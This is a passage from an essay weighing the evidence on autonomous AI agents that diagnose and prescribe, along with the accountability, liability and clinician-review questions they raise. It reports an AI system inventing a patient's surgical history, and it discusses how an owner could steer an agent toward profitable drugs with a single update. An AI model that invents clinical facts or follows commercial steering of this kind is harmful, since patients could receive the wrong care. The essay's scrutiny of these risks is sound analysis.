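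Newer models do better still on records of real patients. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases, letting AI agents request examination findings, blood tests and scans from the record. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 91.7% correctly. In earlier research, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 admissions, most likely with a somewhat different mix of diseases, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 14 points. The agent was much less accurate on some diseases, including pneumonia (53%) and bleeding around the brain (40%), although only 21 patients had the first and seven had the second.

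Exam questions no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones. The four models in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) scored between 92% and 99% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam, but between 74% and 85% when they diagnosed cases.

A system with high average accuracy could still be dangerous if it told people with emergencies to wait. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that this figure came from four written cases of asthma and a diabetic emergency, each presented in 16 versions. The test also didn't allow clarifying questions and required every answer to be one of four letters.

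They gave the four cases to six other leading models. In the original format, 17% of answers were not urgent enough, compared with 50% in free text. All of these free-text failures advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as too late. Many free-text answers also asked the patient to check for particular signs and go to hospital if they were present. The study of ChatGPT Health therefore doesn't establish that chatbots miss half of emergencies. Same-day advice may still be unsafe, though, because a patient with severe asthma may not be able to wait until the afternoon.

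Very few studies have let an AI system take a history from real patients. In one, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston practice first described their problem to a version of AMIE that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers read the charts of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and identified each final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it for 90% of them and ranked it first for 56%.

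The 90% figure is the useful one for a clinician who wants diagnoses to consider. An agent that prescribes usually has to act on its first choice, so the 56% figure is more relevant to autonomous treatment, although several diagnoses on a list may call for the same drug.

Doctors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans cheaper and more practical. The clinicians had the advantage of receiving AMIE's transcript and then meeting the patients. The patients were also easier cases than average, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English.

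This evidence is enough to reject the general claim that AI reasons worse than doctors. But it doesn't show that patients would do better with AI, because these studies measured diagnoses and plans, not the outcomes of treatment based on them.

### Invented facts and wrong drugs

Respondents to *The Clinician's Veto* feared that AI would make up facts and mishandle drug doses and interactions, and it can. In the Boston clinic, AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still to come, and the supervising physician had to correct the error. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London warned in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that the more fluent a wrong answer sounds, the more dangerous it is.

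But doctors also make mistakes, so an agent's error rate should be compared with theirs. In the 159 simulated consultations, specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in how often they made things up. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues tested a later version on treatment in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). AMIE and a group of 21 primary care physicians each saw actors playing 100 patients over three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's treatments appropriate in 87%, 90% and 94% of cases at the successive visits, against 66%, 62% and 71% for the physicians. AMIE's instructions were also more precise, naming a drug, dose and duration where the physicians were often vague.

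The test suited AMIE because AMIE was designed to search clinical guidelines and the researchers wrote the cases to reflect British guidance. Doctors could consult the guidelines too, but a doctor who sensibly departs from one may lose marks.

The same researchers tested AMIE and physicians on 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references. On the harder questions, with access to the references, AMIE scored 57.9% and the physicians 47.8%. On the easier ones, AMIE scored 73.8% and the physicians 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. These are poor scores for any person or AI prescribing alone. Both improved by about 21 points on the easier questions when they could consult the references, so a prescribing agent should have to check a drug reference for every order instead of relying on its training.

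Models are also much better at diagnosing a disease than at doing everything needed to manage it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives credit for a case only if the model asks all the essential questions, makes the right diagnosis and takes all the necessary clinical actions.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All necessary actions | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
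| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 27.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 12.6% | 7.5% |

Busy doctors also skip steps, and they might not score highly on such a strict standard. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about chaining steps together. An agent could correctly diagnose the woman's cystitis but fail to check her kidney function before ordering nitrofurantoin. The table also shows scores improving quickly, from 27.9% to 49.8% between two Claude models released in the same year. Better models may well remove this weakness, as they have largely removed the earlier one in diagnosis.

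### Poor information

In the emergency room study, the model's lead over doctors was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. This gives some reason to doubt that incomplete records, which one survey respondent complained about, handicap AI more than doctors.

However, both sides in that study had to work from the same text, which a doctor on duty doesn't have to do. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that models are good at using information a physician has gathered, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation. He says they are poor at the rest of the investigation, which can include phoning other people to find out what happened.

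Even when models can question the patient, they miss some of the information needed for a diagnosis. In *CLIMB* (2026), a test with simulated patients, GPT-5.6 identified a disease in 85.7% of cases when given the full record, but in only 70.2% when it had to rely on answers to its own questions. When the patient had a second disease, these figures fell to 77.4% and 61.3%.

The problem is worse when members of the public use the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of three chatbots or any other source they liked. Each participant read about an illness, imagined having it at home, and had to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When the models were given the written scenarios directly, they named a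 relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did significantly worse than people who used other sources, mostly internet searches, and were no better at deciding what to do.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

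The 34.5% figure would not apply directly to an agent that diagnoses and prescribes by itself. Part of the loss came at the end, when the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition but the user did not pick it out from the wrong ones. An autonomous agent would make that choice itself, but the loss at the beginning would remain. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below what they achieved when given the full scenario.

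GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models, and the chatbots were not designed to take a medical history. Newer models appear less sensitive to wording. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) rewrote 400 cases in different styles for a Gemini 4 model. In 22 of them, the wording of the main diagnosis changed, but only in detail. Better questioning also helps. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study Google offered to 5,960 American adults, clinicians rated conversations with agents designed to prepare people for an appointment as more comprehensive than those with a plain chatbot. The study did not test whether the agents reached the right diagnosis.

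Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients, and the models did better than they had with real people. The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. These results weaken the evidence from AMIE's consultations with actors, who are trained to know their symptoms and answer clearly.

A better model can ask about missing information, but a false statement is harder to detect. At the Boston clinic, one patient wanted help with a pregnancy and another with mental health, though their charts listed other problems. Bao and colleagues traced each of the four errors their own agent made with confidence to a single imaging report. If the woman with cystitis has kidney disease that nobody has told her about, she will type that she has none, and even perfect reasoning will lead to the wrong drug. A doctor relying on the same form would make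 the same mistake, so the remedy is a recent blood test or access to her full record, whoever prescribes.

### The missing examination

Most of the impressive results come from studies that use text, which suits language models. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues say their study leaves out what doctors see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. If these cues matter, doctors should do better against the models when both can see and hear the patient.

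The objections held up in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), which compared primary care physicians with an AI "co-clinician" in 30 telehealth encounters each. The physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, compared with 73% for the AI, and 90% for their management plans, compared with 82%. With so few encounters, the true differences could be small. But the physicians equalled or beat the AI in every area, with the largest gaps in empathy, checking that patients understood, and taking a thorough history. This nearly reverses the result of AMIE's text chats, where actors playing patients preferred the AI on almost everything, so some of AMIE's advantage may have come from making doctors type.

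AI can already interpret some sights and sounds. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a training simulator in which patients get worse if treatment is late. The model used images, sound and text to stabilise virtual patients in four acute cases. It did at least as well as medical students, though it talked to the patients less. The simulator supplies examination findings whenever the player asks for them, but with a real patient somebody has to carry out the physical examination.

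Better models will probably close much of the gap on video, but no model can press on the woman's back. Neither can a doctor on a video call, and doctors already treat some patients that way. The objection therefore applies to remote care in general, and is strongest for illnesses in which a physical sign would change the treatment. An agent could send these patients to a nurse or clinic for the examination, but this would work only if the agent recognised that an examination was needed and the patient went.

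### Losing track of the patient

Clinicians also fear that nobody will notice when a treatment fails. This fear would be supported if deterioration went unnoticed more often in patients treated by an agent than in similar patients treated by doctors. The studies of diagnosis can't show whether this happens, because they stop at the diagnosis or the plan.

Liévin and colleagues came closest to testing follow-up care by tracking each simulated patient through three visits. The AI system, AMIE, adjusted its plans as symptoms and test results changed. At the second visit, specialists approved its follow-up recommendations in every case, compared with 97% of cases for the physicians. The system can therefore judge what should happen next, but the actors always came back, so the study did not test what happens when patients do not return.

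In the Boston study, the clinic handled follow-up. Two patients missed the appointments that followed their chats with AMIE, and the researchers learned from the charts that both had later seen their own doctor and come to no harm. An online service whose responsibility ends with the prescription would have no such charts for checking what happened to its patients.

This is a fault in how a service is organised, so a more accurate model wouldn't fix it, but software may be a cheaper fix than more doctors' time. An agent could message every patient with cystitis after two days, which few practices have the staff to do, and refer anyone with a fever to a clinician. Prescription renewals are harder, because the designer would first have to know that doctors use renewal requests to keep track of patients.

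### Commercial steering

The last worry is that whoever owns an agent could make it favour profitable drugs. High accuracy would not rule this out, because several drugs are often acceptable for the same illness. An agent that always chose the most expensive of them could get full marks for treatment in every study described above.

There is little evidence on whether commercial deals steer an agent's choices. An independent auditor could test for this by giving an agent the same cases before and after its owner signed a deal with a drug company, or by comparing its choices across thousands of patients with those of doctors treating similar people. Both tests would require access that companies may not want to give. Faisal objected that the *Science* study used a closed commercial model whose training data is secret, so outsiders can't fully audit it. He has an interest in this objection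 because he leads a project to build an open alternative.

Commercial interests are involved in both the research and the debate. Google employees took part in all the AMIE studies, and Microsoft tested its own orchestrator. Zeke Emanuel and three co-authors argued that autonomous AI may soon beat doctors. One of them, Neal Khosla, is chief executive of Curai Health, and another, Vinod Khosla, has investments in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The evidence may still be sound, but these companies and investors stand to gain if regulators accept it. Rodman, whose results the companies could quote, told Harvard Magazine, for *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, that they do not support "AI doctor companies" that want to cut doctors out or minimise their supervision.

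Drug companies also try to influence doctors, but they have to persuade them one at a time, and some refuse. The owner of a prescribing agent could change its prescribing for every patient in a single update, and making the model more capable would only make it follow the new instructions more reliably.

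## Who is accountable when no clinician made the decision?

Even an AI agent that was better than doctors at every step would injure some patients. A patient injured by a doctor knows whom to question, whom to report and whom to sue. If an unsupervised agent wrote the prescription, the patient might have to complain to several organisations, each of which could refer her to another. At worst, it would be unfair to hold any person or organisation responsible for the harm, a situation known as a responsibility gap.

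### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

Being responsible for a harm can mean causing it, deserving blame for it, having to explain it or having to pay for it. When a doctor carelessly prescribes the wrong drug and it harms the patient, the doctor has caused the harm, deserves the blame and has to explain it, but an insurer usually pays.

With an agent, these can fall on different parties. Suppose the woman who messaged the online service actually had an early kidney infection. The agent didn't ask about back pain because the developer's latest update had dropped the question. It ordered nitrofurantoin, and three days later she was in hospital with bacteria in her blood.

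| | A manager at the service knew about the missing question and left the agent running | Nobody knew, and the developer had tested the update thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The developer, through its update, and the service, through its agent's order | The same parties |
| Who deserves blame? | The manager, and perhaps whoever discouraged shutdowns | Probably nobody |
| Who must explain? | The service's medical director, who has the records | The medical director, with the developer's help |
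| Who must compensate her? | The service or its insurer | The developer, the service or nobody, depending on the law |

Patients can be harmed without anyone being to blame, even when no AI is involved. A doctor can properly prescribe an antibiotic to someone with no history of allergy, who then has a severe reaction. The doctor owes the patient an explanation but has done nothing wrong. So patients can't be entitled to have someone to blame for every injury, but they can reasonably expect that someone was in a position to prevent carelessness and would have been to blame for it.

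*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that distinguishes between gaps in accountability, blame and compensation. The report also identifies a gap that exists before anyone is hurt, when nobody has the duty to make sure that a machine avoids harm. In the woman's case, that would mean nobody was responsible for checking that the updated agent still asked about back pain.

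### The argument from accountability

Clinicians' worries about who answers for an agent's mistakes can be set out as an argument:

1. A patient exposed to the risks of a diagnosis or a drug is owed someone who can explain the decision and face sanctions if it was a bad one.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they had enough control over and knew enough about.
3. When an agent works unsupervised, the clinician does not control the decision, the developer does not know the patient's case, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
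4. So nobody can fairly answer for the decision.
5. So it is wrong to let the agent make it.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli et al., 2020) traces the requirement of control and knowledge for responsibility back to Aristotle. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies it to machines that learn. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by explaining how the machine will behave, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour depends on what it has learned.

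One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. If the software tells a healthy person that they have cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame a programmer who did everything possible and disclosed its limits. Having an expert check every result would defeat the software's purpose.

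Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wanted law and moral practice to deal with the responsibility gap. His argument therefore supports the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does, but not the claim that using it is wrong.

Brown and Yamoah describe a real case, tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software designed to read chest X-rays where no trained reader is present. Patients do not learn that software read their X-ray or how often it errs, and they have no formal way to ask for a clinician's check. Brown and Yamoah say that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, and that accountability becomes unclear when no clinician reviews the result. But a screening programme could tell patients about the software and its error rate, and give them a person to contact, without putting a radiologist in every clinic.

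The argument that it is wrong to use a system when nobody can be held responsible for its decisions comes from the ethics of war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the decision, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He concludes that using weapons without such a person would be unethical.

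The argument does not transfer easily to medicine, although patients deserve at least as much respect as enemy soldiers. Unlike an enemy soldier, a patient can agree to use the agent and hopes to benefit from it, and banning it might leave her with no treatment. Her consent doesn't settle the matter, because agreeing to a risk is different from agreeing that nobody will answer for it. Still, a patient who can't reach a doctor might reasonably prefer an accurate machine with poor accountability to no care.

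Sparrow also has in mind machines that act on goals of their own. He accepts that if a weapon is only somewhat unpredictable, the officer who orders its use may still be responsible when it hits the wrong people, as with long-range artillery. An agent that picks nitrofurantoin from a guideline seems closer to artillery than to a soldier. If so, Sparrow's reasoning implies that the service that chose to use it remains responsible.

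Even a doctor who makes the final decision may be unable to tell whether the AI's diagnosis is reliable. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) argues that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate but also makes it harder to judge whether a particular diagnosis is reliable, which could undermine clinicians' authority as experts. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, adds that two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning and find each other's errors, which a doctor and an algorithm cannot properly do. Most authors in the review still hold physicians responsible when AI does much of the work. That is defensible if the physician chose to rely on the AI and could have done otherwise, but hard to defend if the physician never saw the case.

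### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people usually blame someone for a serious accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the blame often falls on the human nearest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

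One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they relied on misleading readings from another tank. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident, but kept the reactor running. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and much of the public still blamed the operators after investigators described wider failures.

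At the online service, the human closest to the decision could be a doctor whose name is on thousands of orders but who reads almost none of them. It could also be the pharmacist who dispenses the nitrofurantoin and may be the only licensed professional to handle the woman's order before she takes the drug. Neither could have known that the agent had stopped asking about back pain.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which doctors are responsible whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. They also describe how developers avoid responsibility by claiming to supply only a tool, while the organisations that deploy it do so by pointing to the developers' promises about what it can do.

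Elish's work therefore supports the clinicians' fear of becoming the default defendant. A doctor could believe that an agent is safer than any colleague and still sensibly refuse to be accountable for its decisions. Her work also counts against requiring a doctor's signature, the easiest remedy. A signature would give the patient someone to blame, but the doctor might have had no real chance of preventing the harm.

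### Is there really a gap?

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that the developer knows too little to be responsible. Nobody at the company knew about this woman, but ignorance excuses people only if it isn't due to their own negligence, as Habli and colleagues point out, and loss of control excuses them only if it isn't due to recklessness. A company that releases an agent without finding out how often it misses kidney infections has no such excuse.

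A company that does find out will know a rate, for instance that the agent misses three infections in every thousand patients. Medicine depends on this kind of knowledge, although Matthias dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. A drug company cannot know which patient will have a rare reaction, but it is responsible for deciding to sell the drug at a known rate of harm and for warning people about it. Similarly, the developer and the service may never have decided to give this woman nitrofurantoin, but they decided to let the agent treat thousands of women like her, and they had both control and knowledge when they did.

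Matthias was also concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. The models behind many current agents stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model that patients will use, but not every conversation patients might have with it.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. In Danaher's summary of the reasoning, if people can trace a machine's action back to a human, that human is responsible. If they can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then the demand to hold someone responsible is misplaced.

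The woman has good reason to expect an answer from someone, because a company chose to put an agent where she would otherwise have met a doctor. The same demand would be misplaced after a lightning strike. Tigard's later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), helps explain what she might want from an answer. People express anger at someone who has harmed them partly to get an apology and a change in behaviour. The service can apologise, and the developer can restore the missing question for every future patient.

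Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision violates at least one of them. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice and may suffer for years afterwards. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that suffering, but the benefit is lost if people then blame the human who delegated it.

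Treating cystitis is not a tragic choice, because nobody has to sacrifice one patient to help another and the right treatment is usually clear once the diagnosis is. Danaher's argument therefore gives little support to a company that wants to avoid answering for routine prescriptions, and he warns that companies could use a machine's complexity as an excuse. He discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher resists this objection for tragic choices, but it seems right for a service that uses an agent to treat cystitis.

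In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener claims that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right and deserve no blame. He borrows the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss this as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it and an assurance that he took care.

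If an autonomous lorry hits someone, Kiener expects many people to be in a similar position, including the engineers, the testers and the staff who checked that the lorry met the rules. In the case of the woman with cystitis, these people would include those who wrote the update, those who tested it and the service's medical director. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. He argues that it best explains cases like the lorry driver's, but does not claim to have proved it. The idea fits medicine well, though, because doctors already owe patients an explanation after a complication that was nobody's fault.

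Having many responsible people may not help a patient if each refers her to the others. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that people harmed by an autonomous system often cannot reach the people behind it, who therefore never have to face the victims' responses. An engineer who never hears from a patient has not been held accountable in practice, whatever duties philosophers say the engineer has.

One solution is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", agreeing to answer for whatever autonomous machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that responsibility should be shared along the military chain of command. Both ideas could work in a health service. A medical director could agree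 to answer for an agent's prescriptions, while the developer remained responsible for faults in the software.

Volunteering to be responsible removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, since nobody is blamed for a risk they did not accept. But a junior doctor who must sign to keep a job has hardly volunteered. Whoever accepts responsibility also needs the power to stop the agent. Without it, even a director would take the blame for a system they could not control.

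*The Clinician's Veto* argues that average accuracy figures, published when a system is released, can't show who was at fault in a particular case. Determining fault requires the agent to record how it reached each decision and how confident it was. The researchers suggest that if several treatments were defensible and a clinician chose one, responsibility more naturally rests with the clinician. If the agent acted on a kind of patient it had seldom encountered in training, responsibility rests more plausibly with the developer who failed to make it stop.

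### What the law would do

A court could compensate the woman without settling this debate, but it would need a legal basis for making somebody pay. Malpractice claims usually rest on negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and injured her as a result. She cannot sue the software, so she would have to show that the service monitored it badly or that the developer designed or tested it badly.

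Suing the developer could be harder than suing a doctor. A doctor who never asked about fever or back pain might well have been negligent. A developer could have taken every reasonable precaution and still released an agent that skipped the question. The woman might then lose her case over a mistake that a doctor would have had to pay for.

Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A patient injured by a hospital nurse's negligence can usually claim against the hospital. But this rule depends on an employee's negligence, and the law does not treat software as an employee. A service that replaced its doctors with an AI agent might reduce its liability without making anyone safer. Courts or legislators could prevent this by treating the agent's mistakes as they would an employee's. That seems fair, because the service profits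 from the work and chooses who or what does it.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. The defect can be in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. The woman could argue that a safer design was available, since the previous version of the agent asked about back pain. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, while the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability explicitly includes it. One wrong prescription does not prove a defect, however, because even an agent that is safer than doctors will make some mistakes.

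The law on drug warnings depends even more directly on a human prescriber. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, a drug company usually fulfils its duty to warn by warning the prescriber rather than the patient. Nitrofurantoin, for example, occasionally damages the lungs. The company warns doctors, who weigh the danger for each patient and explain what to watch for.

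If an agent prescribes alone, no person does that weighing, and the main reason for the rule disappears. A court could then require the drug company to warn patients directly. American courts have set some precedent for this by refusing to apply the rule to mass vaccination programmes in which no doctor assessed each person. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law also calls for warnings to patients when a company has reason to know that no health professional will be able to reduce the risk.

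Alternatively, a court could treat the agent's developer as the intermediary, with a duty to make the agent act on the drug company's warnings. This would probably protect patients better than another leaflet, because the developer could apply a new warning to every prescription at once, while a leaflet leaves a sick person to interpret the warning without a doctor. Patients would be worst off if a court excused the drug company from liability because it had warned the developer, but did not make the developer liable in the doctor's place.

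Developers could avoid much of this uncertainty by accepting liability themselves. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, for instance by carrying malpractice insurance. The AMA reasons that developers are best placed to manage the risk. Digital Diagnostics, an American company whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, has said it carries such insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended.

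Doctronic, the company that supplies Utah's AI agent for renewing prescriptions, disclaims liability for the system in its terms of service, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A court may not enforce this disclaimer. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence because patients who need treatment are in no position to bargain. But a patient who believes the disclaimer is binding may never bring a claim.

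The AMA wants developers to be liable for autonomous AI, but it also wants that AI to work at the direction of the treating physician. These positions are in tension, because a developer's lawyers would argue that whoever directs the system should be liable for what it does.

### Does someone have to decide every case?

The accountability argument is a good reason to give a patient a named party who can explain what happened, put it right and pay for the harm. An AI agent whose owner disclaims liability and keeps no usable records would not meet that standard, even if it were more accurate than any doctor.

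The argument doesn't show that a human must decide every case. In many hospital laboratories, software releases routine blood results that no person has looked at, and the laboratory's director answers for the quality of the service. The director doesn't make each decision but controls how the laboratory makes them, and can stop the automatic release if the results look wrong. A medical director with the same authority over a prescribing agent could answer for its prescriptions.

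*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) objects that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool, because a tool has no capacity for ethical judgement. This is a good reason not to blame the software, but the people who run the company that owns it do have that capacity.

A harder objection is that no one may be able to explain the decision. A doctor can tell the woman why she got nitrofurantoin, but a medical director can only report what the agent recorded, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Doctors' accounts of their own decisions can be unreliable too, and an agent's decision is easier to test afterward. Investigators could run the woman's case again with back pain added and see whether the agent would still order the drug. They can't do that with a doctor, who already knows how the case turned out.

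This will not be enough for people who think every patient deserves a human being's judgement. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's position that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions", and interprets it to mean that practitioners must be able to question and override an algorithm, not merely be present. Someone could believe that patients deserve human judgement even if every injured patient received an honest explanation and generous compensation, so this belief needs its own justification, such as the value of the relationship between patient and clinician.

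Accountability alone is also no stronger an objection to prescribing than to diagnosis. Had the agent diagnosed cystitis and advised the woman to drink water and rest, her kidney infection would still have gone untreated, and she would have been owed the same explanation. In practice, though, a diagnosis often goes to a clinician, who can question it, choose the treatment and take responsibility for what follows. When the agent prescribes directly from its own diagnosis, no clinician has that role. The case for deciding in advance who will be accountable is therefore strongest when an agent does both.

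## Does a clinician's review make an AI decision safer?

When a clinician checks each AI decision, an injured patient has someone to question, but the check doesn't necessarily prevent the injury. Reviewers miss some of the AI's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong fairly often, checking every case reduces errors. A very accurate AI may make fewer errors alone than with a reviewer. Even then, review could still reduce harm to patients if the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones.

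### The argument that doctors make good AI worse

Zeke Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made the case against review in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. In the article's opening, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they dispute physician Robert Wachter's view that doctors aided by AI will give the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than the two together, and a doctor who stays to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They limit this claim to mental work, such as diagnosing and choosing drugs.

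Emanuel said in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. He said a doctor's correction becomes more likely to be the mistake as the AI improves.

The Khoslas' ties to Curai Health and OpenAI give them a financial interest in this conclusion. A virtual clinic like Curai would save money if the law did not require a doctor to approve every case. Neal Khosla says Curai set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core mental work.

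According to Medical Economics, the article acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, that doctors still match or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on patients with atypical features, and that language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which makes it hard to say when AI has overtaken them in practice.

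### How people and AI perform together

The argument relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did the same task. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive number in the table means that people and AI did better together.

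| People and AI together, compared with | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When they had to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

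These results are averages over very different tasks, only some of them medical. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A doctor who checks an AI agent's finished prescription also makes the final decision, but may behave differently from someone who uses AI advice to decide, because the prescription stands if the doctor does nothing.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI did different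 parts of the task, although the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

The *JAMA* article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat whichever of the two did better alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the same review, by Liu and colleagues, found that AI generally helped clinicians, and that they did better when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. An online service uses the less successful arrangement when it has an agent complete an order and then asks a doctor to approve it.

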